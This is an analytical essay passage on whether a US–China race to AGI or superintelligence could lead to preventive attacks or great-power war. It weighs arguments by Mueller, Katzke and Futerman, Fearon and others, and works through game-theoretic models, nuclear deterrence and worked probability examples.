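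These actions differ in how destructive they are and how easily the victim can tell who was responsible. The United States would know who had bombed its data centres, but it might not recognise subtle sabotage as an attack. Mueller notes that an attack small enough to hide is likely to achieve less. A state therefore has to choose between attacks that might set a rival back by years but could start a war, and safer attacks that may delay the rival only briefly. This trade-off makes preventive attacks more likely than preventive wars.

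The choice of target also doesn't reveal the cause of a war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, but it wasn't fighting to stop the development of AGI. Mueller makes a similar point about Taiwan, where either side might attack the other's AI industry in a war that started for other reasons.

Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into three approaches. One is to **protect and preempt**, which mostly means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A state might hide facilities, harden them, or spread its computing over many sites so that losing one matters little. It has to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Defence also does little to discourage an attacker who would lose almost nothing by trying. At its most aggressive, this approach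 includes striking an adversary's weapons before it can use them, which could start the war it was supposed to prevent.

Governments can also **threaten and respond**. Nuclear weapons probably deter a large attack on the American or Chinese AI industry, because even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening. They are less useful against limited sabotage, because hardly anyone would expect a nuclear response to it. A threat to retaliate in kind would not always work either, because a state that is losing the race might accept serious damage to its own AI programme if it could do more harm to the leader's. Clear red lines make a threat more credible, but they also show an adversary how far it can safely go. Threats work badly if the attacker expects to remain anonymous.

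The remaining approach is to **reassure and reward** a rival so that it prefers peace. A state could share technology, let others inspect its programme, or leave some of its facilities open to attack as a sign of good faith. Mueller doubts that this will be easy between the United States and China, because reputations change slowly and governments judge a rival more by what it does than by what it says. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well.

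Some of these measures conflict, since a state can't protect its data centres as well as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival. Greater resilience and better ways of identifying attackers are easier to combine with the other approaches, since neither is very threatening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, centre their proposal on resilience. They want the United States to be able to withstand attacks and counter new AI-enabled weapons, rather than stake its security on winning the race. In the calculation above, resilience lowers e, the share of the expected loss that an attack would prevent, so it discourages attacks even if leaders still believe that AGI will be decisive.

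### What leaders believe, and when

Mueller thinks the risk of attack depends more on what leaders believe AI can do than on how fast AGI is actually approaching or what it would change. The table shows how leaders' beliefs can differ from what AI can actually do.

| | Leaders expect little change | Leaders expect a decisive shift |
|---|---|---|
| **AI would in fact change little** | No reason for a preventive attack | A state may attack over a danger that doesn't exist |
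| **AI would in fact be decisive** | A state may notice the danger only when it can no longer stop it | A state has a motive, and may attack if it expects to succeed at a tolerable cost |

Leaders could misjudge their rivals' intentions as well as the technology. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts responded to AlphaGo, the AI company DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If governments view private research this way, a commercial project with no military purpose could still alarm them.

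As with nuclear programmes, uncertainty could make a preventive attack more or less likely. RAND notes that it may strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but may also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

Cotton-Barratt hoped that understanding the strategic situation better would help leaders avoid war. But if Burdette and Demelash are right, convincing leaders that AGI will be decisive could make a preventive attack more tempting. Clark sees this as a dilemma, though he notes that most people would think it crazy to keep policymakers uninformed. A briefing on AGI's power may be less dangerous if it also explains how little a strike might achieve and how easily it could escalate.

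In a conditional forecast, then, the level of AI, m, affects preventive war mainly through what leaders expect while they still have time to act. A laggard has to be convinced before its rival can use AGI to protect itself, and a state with a monopoly before its challenger catches up. Unlike the laggard, the state with the monopoly has already seen its own system work, which is another reason to take RAND's ordering seriously.

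Suppose the chance of a preventive war between great powers is 6% if leaders become convinced in time that AI will be decisive, and zero if they don't. If the chance of their becoming convinced in time is 10% under modest disruption and 50% under extreme disruption, the chance of such a war rises from 0.6% to 3%. If an intelligence explosion were so fast or secret that leaders had only a 15% chance of realising in time, the chance of war under extreme disruption would be 0.9%. Forecasters therefore have to estimate both how disruptive AI will become and how disruptive leaders will expect it to be while an attack could still succeed.

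## Would a decisive superintelligence make war rational?

A leader could start a preventive war by misjudging AI, but even one who understood it perfectly might do so if the first state to build superintelligence would gain power over every other. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman grant that assumption and argue that it makes a race extremely dangerous. Fearon rejects it in his chapter for Perry World House because he thinks a state with nuclear weapons would remain very hard to conquer even if its enemy had superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is about whether superintelligence would let a state find submarines and mobile missile launchers and intercept missiles, so evidence could narrow it.

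### How the case for racing becomes a case for attack

Katzke and Futerman's argument about war runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence gives the first state that builds it a decisive military advantage over every state without it.
2. States understand this before anyone has built it.
3. States act rationally and put their own survival first.
4. A rival's project is therefore a threat to a state's survival.
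5. A state can attack the project before the rival finishes it, and a limited attack may be less dangerous than letting the project succeed.
6. A race to superintelligence therefore carries a serious risk of great-power war.

Katzke and Futerman take the first three premises from people who want the United States to race, and don't try to prove them. The case for racing depends on these premises. If superintelligence gave no decisive advantage, the United States could tolerate coming second, and if China didn't understand its importance, there would be nobody to race against. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts these reasons for racing also has to accept that there is a danger of war.

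A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in military power. If the improvement were gradual, other states could keep up by building similar systems, or see the advantage coming and intervene. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities is not at that enemy's mercy.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state might race to build superintelligence without much risk of war. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence can do, but then there would be no race. A state might hide its project, but its data centres, energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away. Or rivals might hold off from attacking because they expect to win themselves, which requires a very close race with no time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either. If rivals can steal the technology, the leader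 loses its lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

They also cite a war game about a race to very advanced AI, in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence about real governments, because players know from the start how much the technology matters and lose nothing real by fighting.

The argument's weakest step is from threat to attack. The attack has to come before the superintelligence exists, while the target's nuclear weapons still work. Katzke and Futerman accept that provoking a full nuclear response would be about as bad as letting the rival succeed. But they think a state might expect to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons.

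Three probabilities determine whether that gamble makes sense. Let d be the chance that the rival, if left alone, becomes able to disarm the state, e the chance that an attack would prevent this, and r the chance that the attack would cause a general nuclear war. Assume that being disarmed and fighting a nuclear war are equally bad. A state that waits faces disaster with probability d. A state that attacks faces it with probability r + (1 − r)(1 − e)d. Attacking is the safer choice if

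r < ed / (1 − (1 − e)d).

If d and e are both 50%, the state should attack as long as the chance of nuclear war is below 33%. If d is only 5%, that threshold drops to about 2.6%. The premises of *The Manhattan Trap* imply a high d, while Fearon's chapter in effect argues that d is low.

### Would rivals rather both hold back?

In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. In a **trust dilemma**, each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does, and defects only out of fear that the other will. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because even the winner could lose control of its system or have a small group use it to seize power at home.

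The table gives one state's payoffs, using their numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table has to be read with the column player's payoff first. Read in the usual order, it would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.)

If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, about 11%. This illustrates why Katzke and Futerman think even inspections that are far from perfect could sustain a treaty.

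The threshold is so low because these payoffs make holding back alone barely worse than a race between both states, which fits badly with the premise that the loser would be at the winner's mercy. If holding back alone is worth −50 instead of 0, a state has to be at least 86% confident that its rival will hold back too. The winner's military advantage therefore makes a treaty harder to trust, as well as making the race dangerous.

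The game turns into a prisoner's dilemma if a state would rather have superintelligence alone than see both sides hold back, for example if racing against a restrained rival is worth 12 instead of 2. A leader who is confident of controlling the system might well have this preference. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If both outcomes are equally bad, a state that puts its survival first would build it unless a treaty reduced the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

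Neither game includes the option to attack. A state that doesn't trust its rival to hold back might attack the rival's project instead of racing, if it believes an attack would work.

### Fearon's reply

Fearon applies his argument to everything from today's AI to superintelligence. He objects to debates in which AI can have any power physics allows, and compares them to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. He argues that if AI could do anything, the only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere, because no government could be trusted with the result.

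He therefore looks for limits on what an AI could do. An AI can't break the laws of physics. If a general chooses a route of attack by tossing coins in private, an AI can't predict the route before the order goes out. It also can't exactly predict events that depend on vast numbers of interactions nobody can observe, because more intelligence doesn't supply the missing information.

Fearon argues that to undo nuclear deterrence, a state would have to either destroy its rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them, which strategists call a splendid first strike, or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

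A first strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps have to go right, and many of them depend on physical equipment such as sensors and missiles. No state can rehearse this against a real enemy arsenal. An AI might therefore devise a plan that would work but be unable to show a leader that it would. Fearon draws on a book in which Edward Geist argues that combining the sensor data well enough may be impossible for any computer, and that defenders can use decoys to make the problem as hard as they like.

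Even a relatively small nuclear arsenal would be hard to destroy completely. According to AI Frontiers, China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. If each of the 600 were a separate target and an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, about six would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be 0.2%. With a 99.9% chance per target, the chance that none survived would still be only 55%. In reality, many warheads share a submarine or a base, so the attacker would have fewer targets. But one successful deception could make many shots fail at once, and the attacker could not measure that risk in advance.

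Fearon argues that disabling the enemy's command networks with cyberattacks would not avoid these difficulties, because the effect would be temporary and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Defenders could also isolate their nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks and protect the remaining links with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper.

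Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the objects a defender has to track. Even a shield that stopped every missile would not stop a bomb smuggled in like drugs or carried towards a port by an underwater drone. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Fearon concedes that all these countermeasures might fail against an AI that could control people's minds, but considers such an AI fanciful.

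A vast economic and conventional military lead would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state. Before nuclear weapons, a country's security depended largely on its size, wealth and allies. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a far smaller economy, yet its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade, and American superiority hasn't forced it to give them up. If superintelligence widened the economic gap between the United States and China, China would still have more nuclear weapons than North Korea needs to deter an invasion.

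Fearon allows that AI might weaken deterrence by reducing the damage an attacker expects from retaliation by today's forces. He thinks the threatened state would respond by making its forces harder to destroy, and that the resulting arms race could itself be costly and dangerous.

### Can AI find the submarines and launchers?

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a June 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Pimpale directly challenges Fearon's conclusion, arguing that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. Pimpale agrees that the attacker would have to do several hard things at once, including finding the submarines, destroying the mobile launchers and preventing a launch on warning (firing as soon as sensors detect an attack). Pimpale explains that such a strike has been nearly impossible because attackers don't know where all the submarines and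 launchers are and lack missiles that are fast and precise enough.

The two sides disagree about how quickly AI could remove these obstacles. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research and development could make it practical for a state to design and field the necessary forces. Fearon expects delays between an idea and its use, so the pace would depend on how much AI can speed up the manufacture of sensors and missiles as well as on how intelligent it is.

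Mobile launchers look like the easier target. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes how drones could watch them persistently while algorithms combine data from many sensors almost in real time. A launcher that drives at 60 km/h could be anywhere within 30 km of its last known position after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the attacker sees it every five minutes, the area shrinks to about 80 square kilometres. But if each launcher travels with nine convincing decoys, the attacker has to track and hit ten times as many objects.

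The 2026 war between the United States and Iran gives some idea of how well AI helps a country destroy an enemy's weapons. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks with help from AI. The war then became a contest in which Iran tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. It lasted for months, and Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles. American forces fell far short of destroying every launcher within minutes, and China is much larger and better defended than Iran. But the United States was not trying to disarm Iran in a single surprise attack.

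**Submarines** are harder to find. The *Texas National Security Review* article says that sensors at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines as they pass. It also describes Task Force Ocean, an American naval research programme that collected ocean data and tried to train AI to track submarines better than people can. But a day after passing a sensor, a submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 180,000 square kilometres if it is free to travel in any direction. An attacker therefore needs to track every submarine continuously. If that became possible throughout the oceans, a state could move its submarines to waters that enemy forces can't reach. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could use Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

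**Launch on warning** protects even missiles whose position everyone knows. In testimony to the American House of Representatives, Gebara (2026) said that China was shifting towards this policy and had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 silos, its fixed underground launch sites. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack, and manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could reduce this to less than ten. A faster strike makes launch on warning less reliable, but it also pushes the defender to decide sooner.

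**Missile defence** matters most in combination with the other methods. Rodriguez, summarising an interview about AI and nuclear deterrence, lists three ways to undermine a second strike: destroying the weapons, disabling the command networks and intercepting what the enemy launches. Fearon mostly considers whether one of these could succeed almost completely by itself, but a state that used all three could tolerate more failures in each. Suppose a first strike destroyed 95% of 600 warheads, cyberattacks stopped orders from reaching half of the remaining 30, and defences intercepted 80% of the 15 that the enemy launched. Three warheads would get through, compared with 120 if the enemy fired all 600 against the same defences.

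Three warheads could still destroy three cities, and an enemy that saw these systems being built would add decoys and more missiles. The attacker would also depend on three systems that it had never tested together in a war. So combining the methods makes Fearon's conclusion less certain but doesn't overturn it. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani are cautious too, and the title of their 80,000 Hours interview claims only that AI "probably" won't end nuclear deterrence.

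The evidence favours Fearon for now, mostly because a disarming strike would be such a large task. The *Texas National Security Review* article concedes that there isn't yet enough evidence to assess AI's effect on nuclear stability empirically, because AI has only begun to enter nuclear systems. A forecaster should therefore give a disarming strike a low but uncertain probability.

### When a state fears for its deterrent

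Even if Fearon is right about the technology, he could be wrong about the risk of war. Brundage argues in the same Perry World House collection that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. The belief would be enough even if it were false, as RAND's work on preventive attack also implies. Brundage thinks the Cold War is a poor guide because the superpowers had many years to develop the idea of mutually assured destruction, build channels for dialogue and learn to trust certain signals, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

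Brundage doesn't estimate how likely this is. Past cases suggest that nuclear states don't usually attack when they fear for their deterrent. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its work on new ways to deliver nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), the Soviet Union built a computer program to assess the risk of an American first strike. In 1983 it raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise but did not attack.

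These responses are also dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that if states' weapons became easier to find, those states would move towards hair-trigger alert and would have to take ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. *Out of the Loop Again* describes how a state might automate retaliation so that a first strike could not prevent it. The *Texas National Security Review* article predicts that the states least confident in their second-strike capability will take the greatest risks with AI in their nuclear forces.

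AI could therefore lead to war by frightening a state into a dangerous nuclear posture, even if the state never decides to attack its rival's AI programme. A false alarm might then start the war. Such a war would count as one in which AI played a part, but not as a war over AI supremacy. RAND reached a similar view in *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), identifying the main danger as AI encouraging people to take catastrophic risks. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) also includes perceptions of technology among the ways AI could affect deterrence.

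Superintelligence might arrive too quickly for a threatened state to respond with new weapons. If rebuilding the deterrent takes five years and the rival needs one year to overcome it, the state is exposed for four. But the rival has to build hardware too, and the threatened state could probably see a one-year buildup happening. The most dangerous threat is one that comes mainly from software, such as a cyber capability that could disable command networks, because an attacker could prepare it quickly and in secret.

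Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, consider preventive war possible but doubtful. They point out that states have fought preventive wars before when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. But superintelligence is still theoretical, and they expect policymakers without concrete evidence of it to dismiss it as science fiction. This contradicts the premise in *The Manhattan Trap* that states understand the stakes in advance. A visible intelligence explosion could give policymakers that evidence. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that force would work. They add that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

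Rendall and colleagues also criticise Fearon's treatment of superintelligence. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that nobody can yet conceive of, and they answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason to set d above zero, but it doesn't justify setting it at 50%, because we can't infer how likely a capability is from the fact that it is unknown. It also leaves most of Fearon's argument intact, since he relies on what an attacker can't observe or test rather than on a prediction of what superintelligence will be like.

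### Reasons to fight while the deterrent still works

Even if a state is safe from invasion, a rival might use superintelligence to coerce it, outgrow it or weaken it from within.

**Coercion** depends on which side will accept more risk. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. In a simple version, a state that values the prize at v and would lose N in a nuclear war will accept a risk of up to v / (v + N). Suppose a state with superintelligence values a disputed island at 5, its weaker rival values it at 20, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The stronger state will accept a risk of up to 4.8% and the weaker one up to 16.7%, so the weaker state can hold out longer.

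Suppose AI improves the stronger state's defences enough to cut its loss in a nuclear war from 100 to 20. It will then accept a risk of up to 20% and can outbid its rival, even though its defences are far from perfect. A partial advantage might therefore be enough to coerce the rival over some issues, although not to conquer it. A weaker state that foresaw this might want to settle the dispute by force before the defences were ready. Fearon would expect it to build more missiles instead, which would raise the stronger state's loss again.

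**Economic eclipse** is a weaker reason for war. If two equal economies grew at 30% and 5% a year, one would be about 8.5 times as large as the other after ten years. Fearon argues that this would not let the richer state conquer the poorer one. But the poorer state could lose its ability to win a conventional war over a third territory, such as Taiwan. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory in such a war, for example by improving China's ability to disable American forces in the Western Pacific. A state that saw its conventional chances falling might attack early, expecting the war to stay non-nuclear. Such a war could count as a great-power war even if neither side's nuclear deterrent failed.

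Two of Fearon's guesses about conventional war imply a smaller risk. He expects AI to favour the defender, because attacking troops have to cross open ground while AI improves the defender's surveillance and aim. He also expects that if both sides can hack each other, neither will know whether its own systems will work, which should make both more cautious about starting a war. He accepts that this caution would disappear if only one side had the advantage in hacking.

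**Subversion** is the threat that nuclear weapons deter least, because it is hard to prove who is behind a propaganda campaign and few would believe a threat to answer one with a nuclear strike. Fearon expects AI to spread distrust and division rather than to give governments control over what people think, but that might still worry a ruling party that fears overthrow. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote of democracies using military superiority to bring about an "eternal 1991", a year that leaders in Beijing and Moscow would associate with the collapse of the Soviet Union.

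The Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons when it collapsed, so a working deterrent does not guarantee that a state survives. But Soviet leaders did not start a great-power war to save their state, even though it had fallen far behind economically. This is only one case, and leaders who blamed a foreign AI for their troubles might behave differently. Still, it suggests that decline without a threat of invasion is a weaker motive for war than losing a nuclear deterrent would be.

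### What would change a forecaster's mind

The table shows which steps of the argument each author accepts.

| | Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent? | Would leaders understand this in time? | Could an attack make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Yes, by assumption | Yes, by assumption | Yes, if a limited attack looks safer than waiting |
| Fearon | Very unlikely | They might panic over a danger that isn't real | No, because the loser would still be hard to conquer |
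| Brundage | Possibly, but belief in it is enough | They might assume the worst | It could seem necessary |
| Rendall and colleagues | Too uncertain to predict | Probably not without concrete evidence | Doubtful, but more likely during a visible intelligence explosion |

The most useful evidence would concern d, the chance that a rival becomes able to disarm a nuclear state. A forecaster should give more weight to *The Manhattan Trap* if a navy tracked another state's missile submarines continuously for weeks, if interceptors beat manoeuvring missiles and decoys in realistic tests, or if AI cut the time from designing a weapon to deploying it in large numbers from years to months. Fearon's view would look stronger if hidden launchers kept surviving wars in which the attacker had excellent AI, or if cheap decoys kept fooling the best sensors.

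Changes in nuclear posture are harder to interpret. A state that disperses its missiles or adopts launch on warning may have learned that its weapons are easier to find, or it may only fear that they are. Fearon sees such changes as countermeasures that make a disarming strike less likely to succeed, while on Brundage's account they might be signs of the fear that leads to war.

A lack of public evidence shouldn't change the forecast much, because a state that could find its rival's submarines would try to keep that secret. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that a state has secretly gained this ability, a 20% chance that convincing signs would become public if it had, and a 2% chance that misleading signs would appear if it hadn't. Seeing no signs would lower the forecaster's probability only to about 4%, while seeing them would raise it to about 34%.

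## How a small or large lead changes the incentives

Even if superintelligence would be decisive, a state's reasons to attack also depend on how far ahead or behind it is, and there are conflicting intuitions about how. When the lead is small, both states can hope to win, and a state that expects to win has little reason to start a war. But the leader could easily lose a small lead, and a short setback to either side could decide the race. Both states may also be unsure who is ahead. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was in fact ahead.

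A large lead is more frightening for the laggard than a small one. The TIME opinion piece *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would threaten to sabotage American data centres rather than let the United States approach a monopoly on power. The leader may also be tempted to use force to keep its monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider more likely than a war to prevent a monopoly. But a laggard that is years behind may see resistance as hopeless, and a leader that is years ahead has time to slow down.

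### When both countries accelerate

The simplest formal model of the race is a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two identical countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risks. One country builds AGI first and receives A. The other receives B, because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c once AGI arrives, from misuse, loss of control over the AI and instability between great powers.

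A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x. The value of doing so, before the cost c, is

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If G is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If G is less than c, they are in a coordination game, which has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, so that G is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If c is 1, both accelerate and each can expect 5, although each could have expected 6 if both had kept to the baseline pace. If c is 3, accelerating alone yields 5.4, which is less than 6, so neither has a reason to break a careful arrangement.

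Even then, the arrangement needs a lot of trust. A country whose rival is already accelerating will incur c whatever it does, so c no longer gives it a reason to hold back. Holding back is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival will too is above G/c, which is 80% in this example. This is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification.

A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes the label in the report's title. In the model, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the parameter values. A larger magnitude should raise A − B, which encourages racing, but it may also raise c, which discourages it.

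Some writers think the first effect will be stronger. Tan models the American–Chinese race as a contest over who moves first, and finds that the shared risk of catastrophe doesn't stop the race if the winner takes everything. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* similarly argues that leaders in such a race would see defeat as worse than catastrophe. If losing in the example were worth −20 instead of 2, G would be 9, and only a cost above 9 could make a careful pace stable.

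The RAND model doesn't show that racing leads to war, because neither country in it can attack or sabotage the other. Great-power instability is part of c, but the countries incur c only when AGI arrives, so the model can't represent a war to prevent AGI. A greater danger of war raises c, which makes the countries in the model more careful.

### When AGI seems close

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly between being careful and accelerating, until one of them builds AGI. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability p, and both countries then earn something from ordinary progress in AI. Each earns C if both are careful and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns F.

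Suppose the countries agree to stay at the baseline pace, and to accelerate for good if either breaks the deal. After rearranging the report's formula, the deal holds if

c + (C − D) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)G + p(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses by breaking the deal, and the right side is what it gains.

This example keeps G at 2.4 and c at 1, the values that led both countries to accelerate when they chose only once, and sets C to 1, D to 0.8 and F to 1.2. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country that breaks the deal loses 2.8 and gains 0.6, so the deal holds. At 50%, it loses 1.2 and gains 1.4, so the deal collapses. Governments' beliefs about when AGI will arrive can therefore change what they do, even if their beliefs about its power stay the same.

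The model uses the same chance of AGI in every round, but real governments probably expect it to rise. A government that expects a deal to collapse in two years has less reason to keep to it today. The example also assumes that careful development has a higher payoff in each round than racing (C is above D), which is doubtful if faster progress brings in more revenue.

### Adding a lead to the model

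The model assumes the two countries are identical, so neither has a lead. A lead is easy to add, and a country's incentive to accelerate then depends on how much accelerating would change its chance of winning.

Suppose the leader wins 95% of the time if both countries choose the same pace, 90% if only the laggard accelerates and 98% if only the leader does. With A − B still at 8, accelerating alone is worth 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 to the laggard and 0.03 × 8 = 0.24 to the leader, compared with 2.4 when the race was level. If c is 1, a lead this large leaves neither country with a reason to accelerate.

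In a draft paper, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) reaches a similar result for teams that choose how much to invest in safety. A team with a large enough advantage may be able to choose the level of safety that is best for society and still win.

But a calmer race doesn't necessarily make war less likely. In the example with a large lead, the laggard can expect only 2.4 at the baseline pace, compared with 6 in a level race, and accelerating would hardly help. A laggard that can't catch up by working faster might consider holding the leader back.

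### When sabotage is an option

Root models a game between the United States and China in which each can sabotage the other. If they play only one round, both choose sabotage, even though economic growth would be highest if they cooperated.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose each country gets a payoff of 4 if neither sabotages the other. If only one does, it gets 5 and its victim gets 1, and if both do, each gets 2. Each country then does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 4.

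Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can support cooperation. One possible explanation is that a breakthrough could end the contest, so the threat of punishment won't restrain a state that expects to win before its rival can carry it out. The same thing happens in the other RAND model when AGI seems close.

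Root's game allows sabotage from the beginning and strikes later. Using it to forecast great-power war also requires estimating how often such attacks would lead to large-scale fighting. Even a small chance per attack could matter if attacks were frequent. Ten acts of sabotage, each with an independent 1% chance of starting a war, would carry a total risk of nearly 10%.

### How much an attack would gain

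An attack on an AI programme is likely to delay it rather than end it, and the value of a delay depends on the lead. Suppose that a one-year lead gives the leader an 88% chance of winning the race and a two-year lead gives it 98%. Suppose also that an attack delays the victim by one year and the victim does not respond in kind. The table follows from these invented assumptions. (The chance of winning with a lead of L years is 1/(1 + e^(−2L)).)

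| Lead | Laggard's chance of winning if nobody attacks | Laggard's chance if it attacks | Laggard's gain from attacking | Leader's gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 88% | 38 points | 38 points |
| 6 months | 27% | 73% | 46 points | 22 points |
| 1 year | 12% | 50% | 38 points | 10 points |
| 2 years | 2% | 12% | 10 points | 2 points |
| 3 years | 0.2% | 2% | Under 2 points | Under 1 point |

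The laggard gains most from attacking when its rival's lead is half as long as the delay the attack would cause. If the delay is one year, an attack turns a six-month deficit into a six-month lead. Attacking becomes less useful as the lead grows beyond that point. A laggard that is three years behind may be terrified, but delaying its rival by one year would hardly improve its chances.

If an attack delayed the rival's programme by four years, the gain would peak at a lead of two years, but if it ended the programme permanently, the gain would keep rising with the lead. Whether a large lead is dangerous therefore depends on how long the damage from an attack would last.

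The calculation holds the stakes constant, but a state that wins by two years may gain more power over the loser than one that wins by two weeks. That would make the laggard's gain from attacking fall less steeply as the lead grows, but would not necessarily reverse the fall. If the stakes were twice as high with a two-year lead as with a one-year lead, the gain would still be only about half as large with the two-year lead.

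The leader gains less from attacking as its lead grows, because a state that is far ahead will probably win the race without attacking. Once it has AGI, it may want to attack to keep its monopoly, but the table covers only the race to reach AGI first.

### What simulations can add

The models leave out fear, confusion and disagreement among advisers, which a simulation with human players can include. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about an American–Chinese race in which either competitor might attack parts of the other's AI industry, using military force, cyberattacks or other means outside normal peacetime conduct. RAND designed the game to study when competitors would launch such attacks, how their beliefs about the timing of AGI affect the risks they accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

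These are the right questions for a conditional forecast, but the answers are tentative. RAND calls its findings from early plays "initial observations and hypotheses." Such games can reveal a reason for attacking that a model left out, but they are a poor measure of how often attacks would happen. If players attacked in three of ten games, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, even before allowing for the difference between players and real leaders. Separating the effect of the lead from the effect of beliefs about timing would take many more games, in which the lead and the beliefs are varied independently.

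An exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* shows how governments might form those beliefs. In the scenario, China had a crash programme to build AGI, and an American company was asking the US government for support. Participants had to judge whether the technical claims behind the Chinese timeline and the company's request were true. A company in that position has a reason to exaggerate the foreign threat, so its government might overestimate a rival's progress.

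### Is the period before AGI the most dangerous?

Kreps thinks this kind of uncertainty is a greater danger than AGI itself. Her chapter for Perry World House starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The problem is worst when neither can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI progress is especially hard to judge because much of it is hidden in datasets, private code and computing clusters. Kreps compares the period before AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the superpowers led to repeated crises.

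Writing in 2025, she expected AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so the uncertain period would be long. Many observers now expect AGI sooner, and faster progress would shorten that period. She also assumes moderate transparency, in which governments can see test results and the scale of training runs even if the code stays secret. She hopes that once AGI exists, governments will use it to simulate crises, for example by modelling how a rival would interpret a blockade. If several countries' simulations followed common standards, their leaders might at least agree on the likely consequences of an action.

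*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly warns that if governments can't tell when a rival's AI is about to become dangerous, they may watch each other with near-paranoia and misread what they see.

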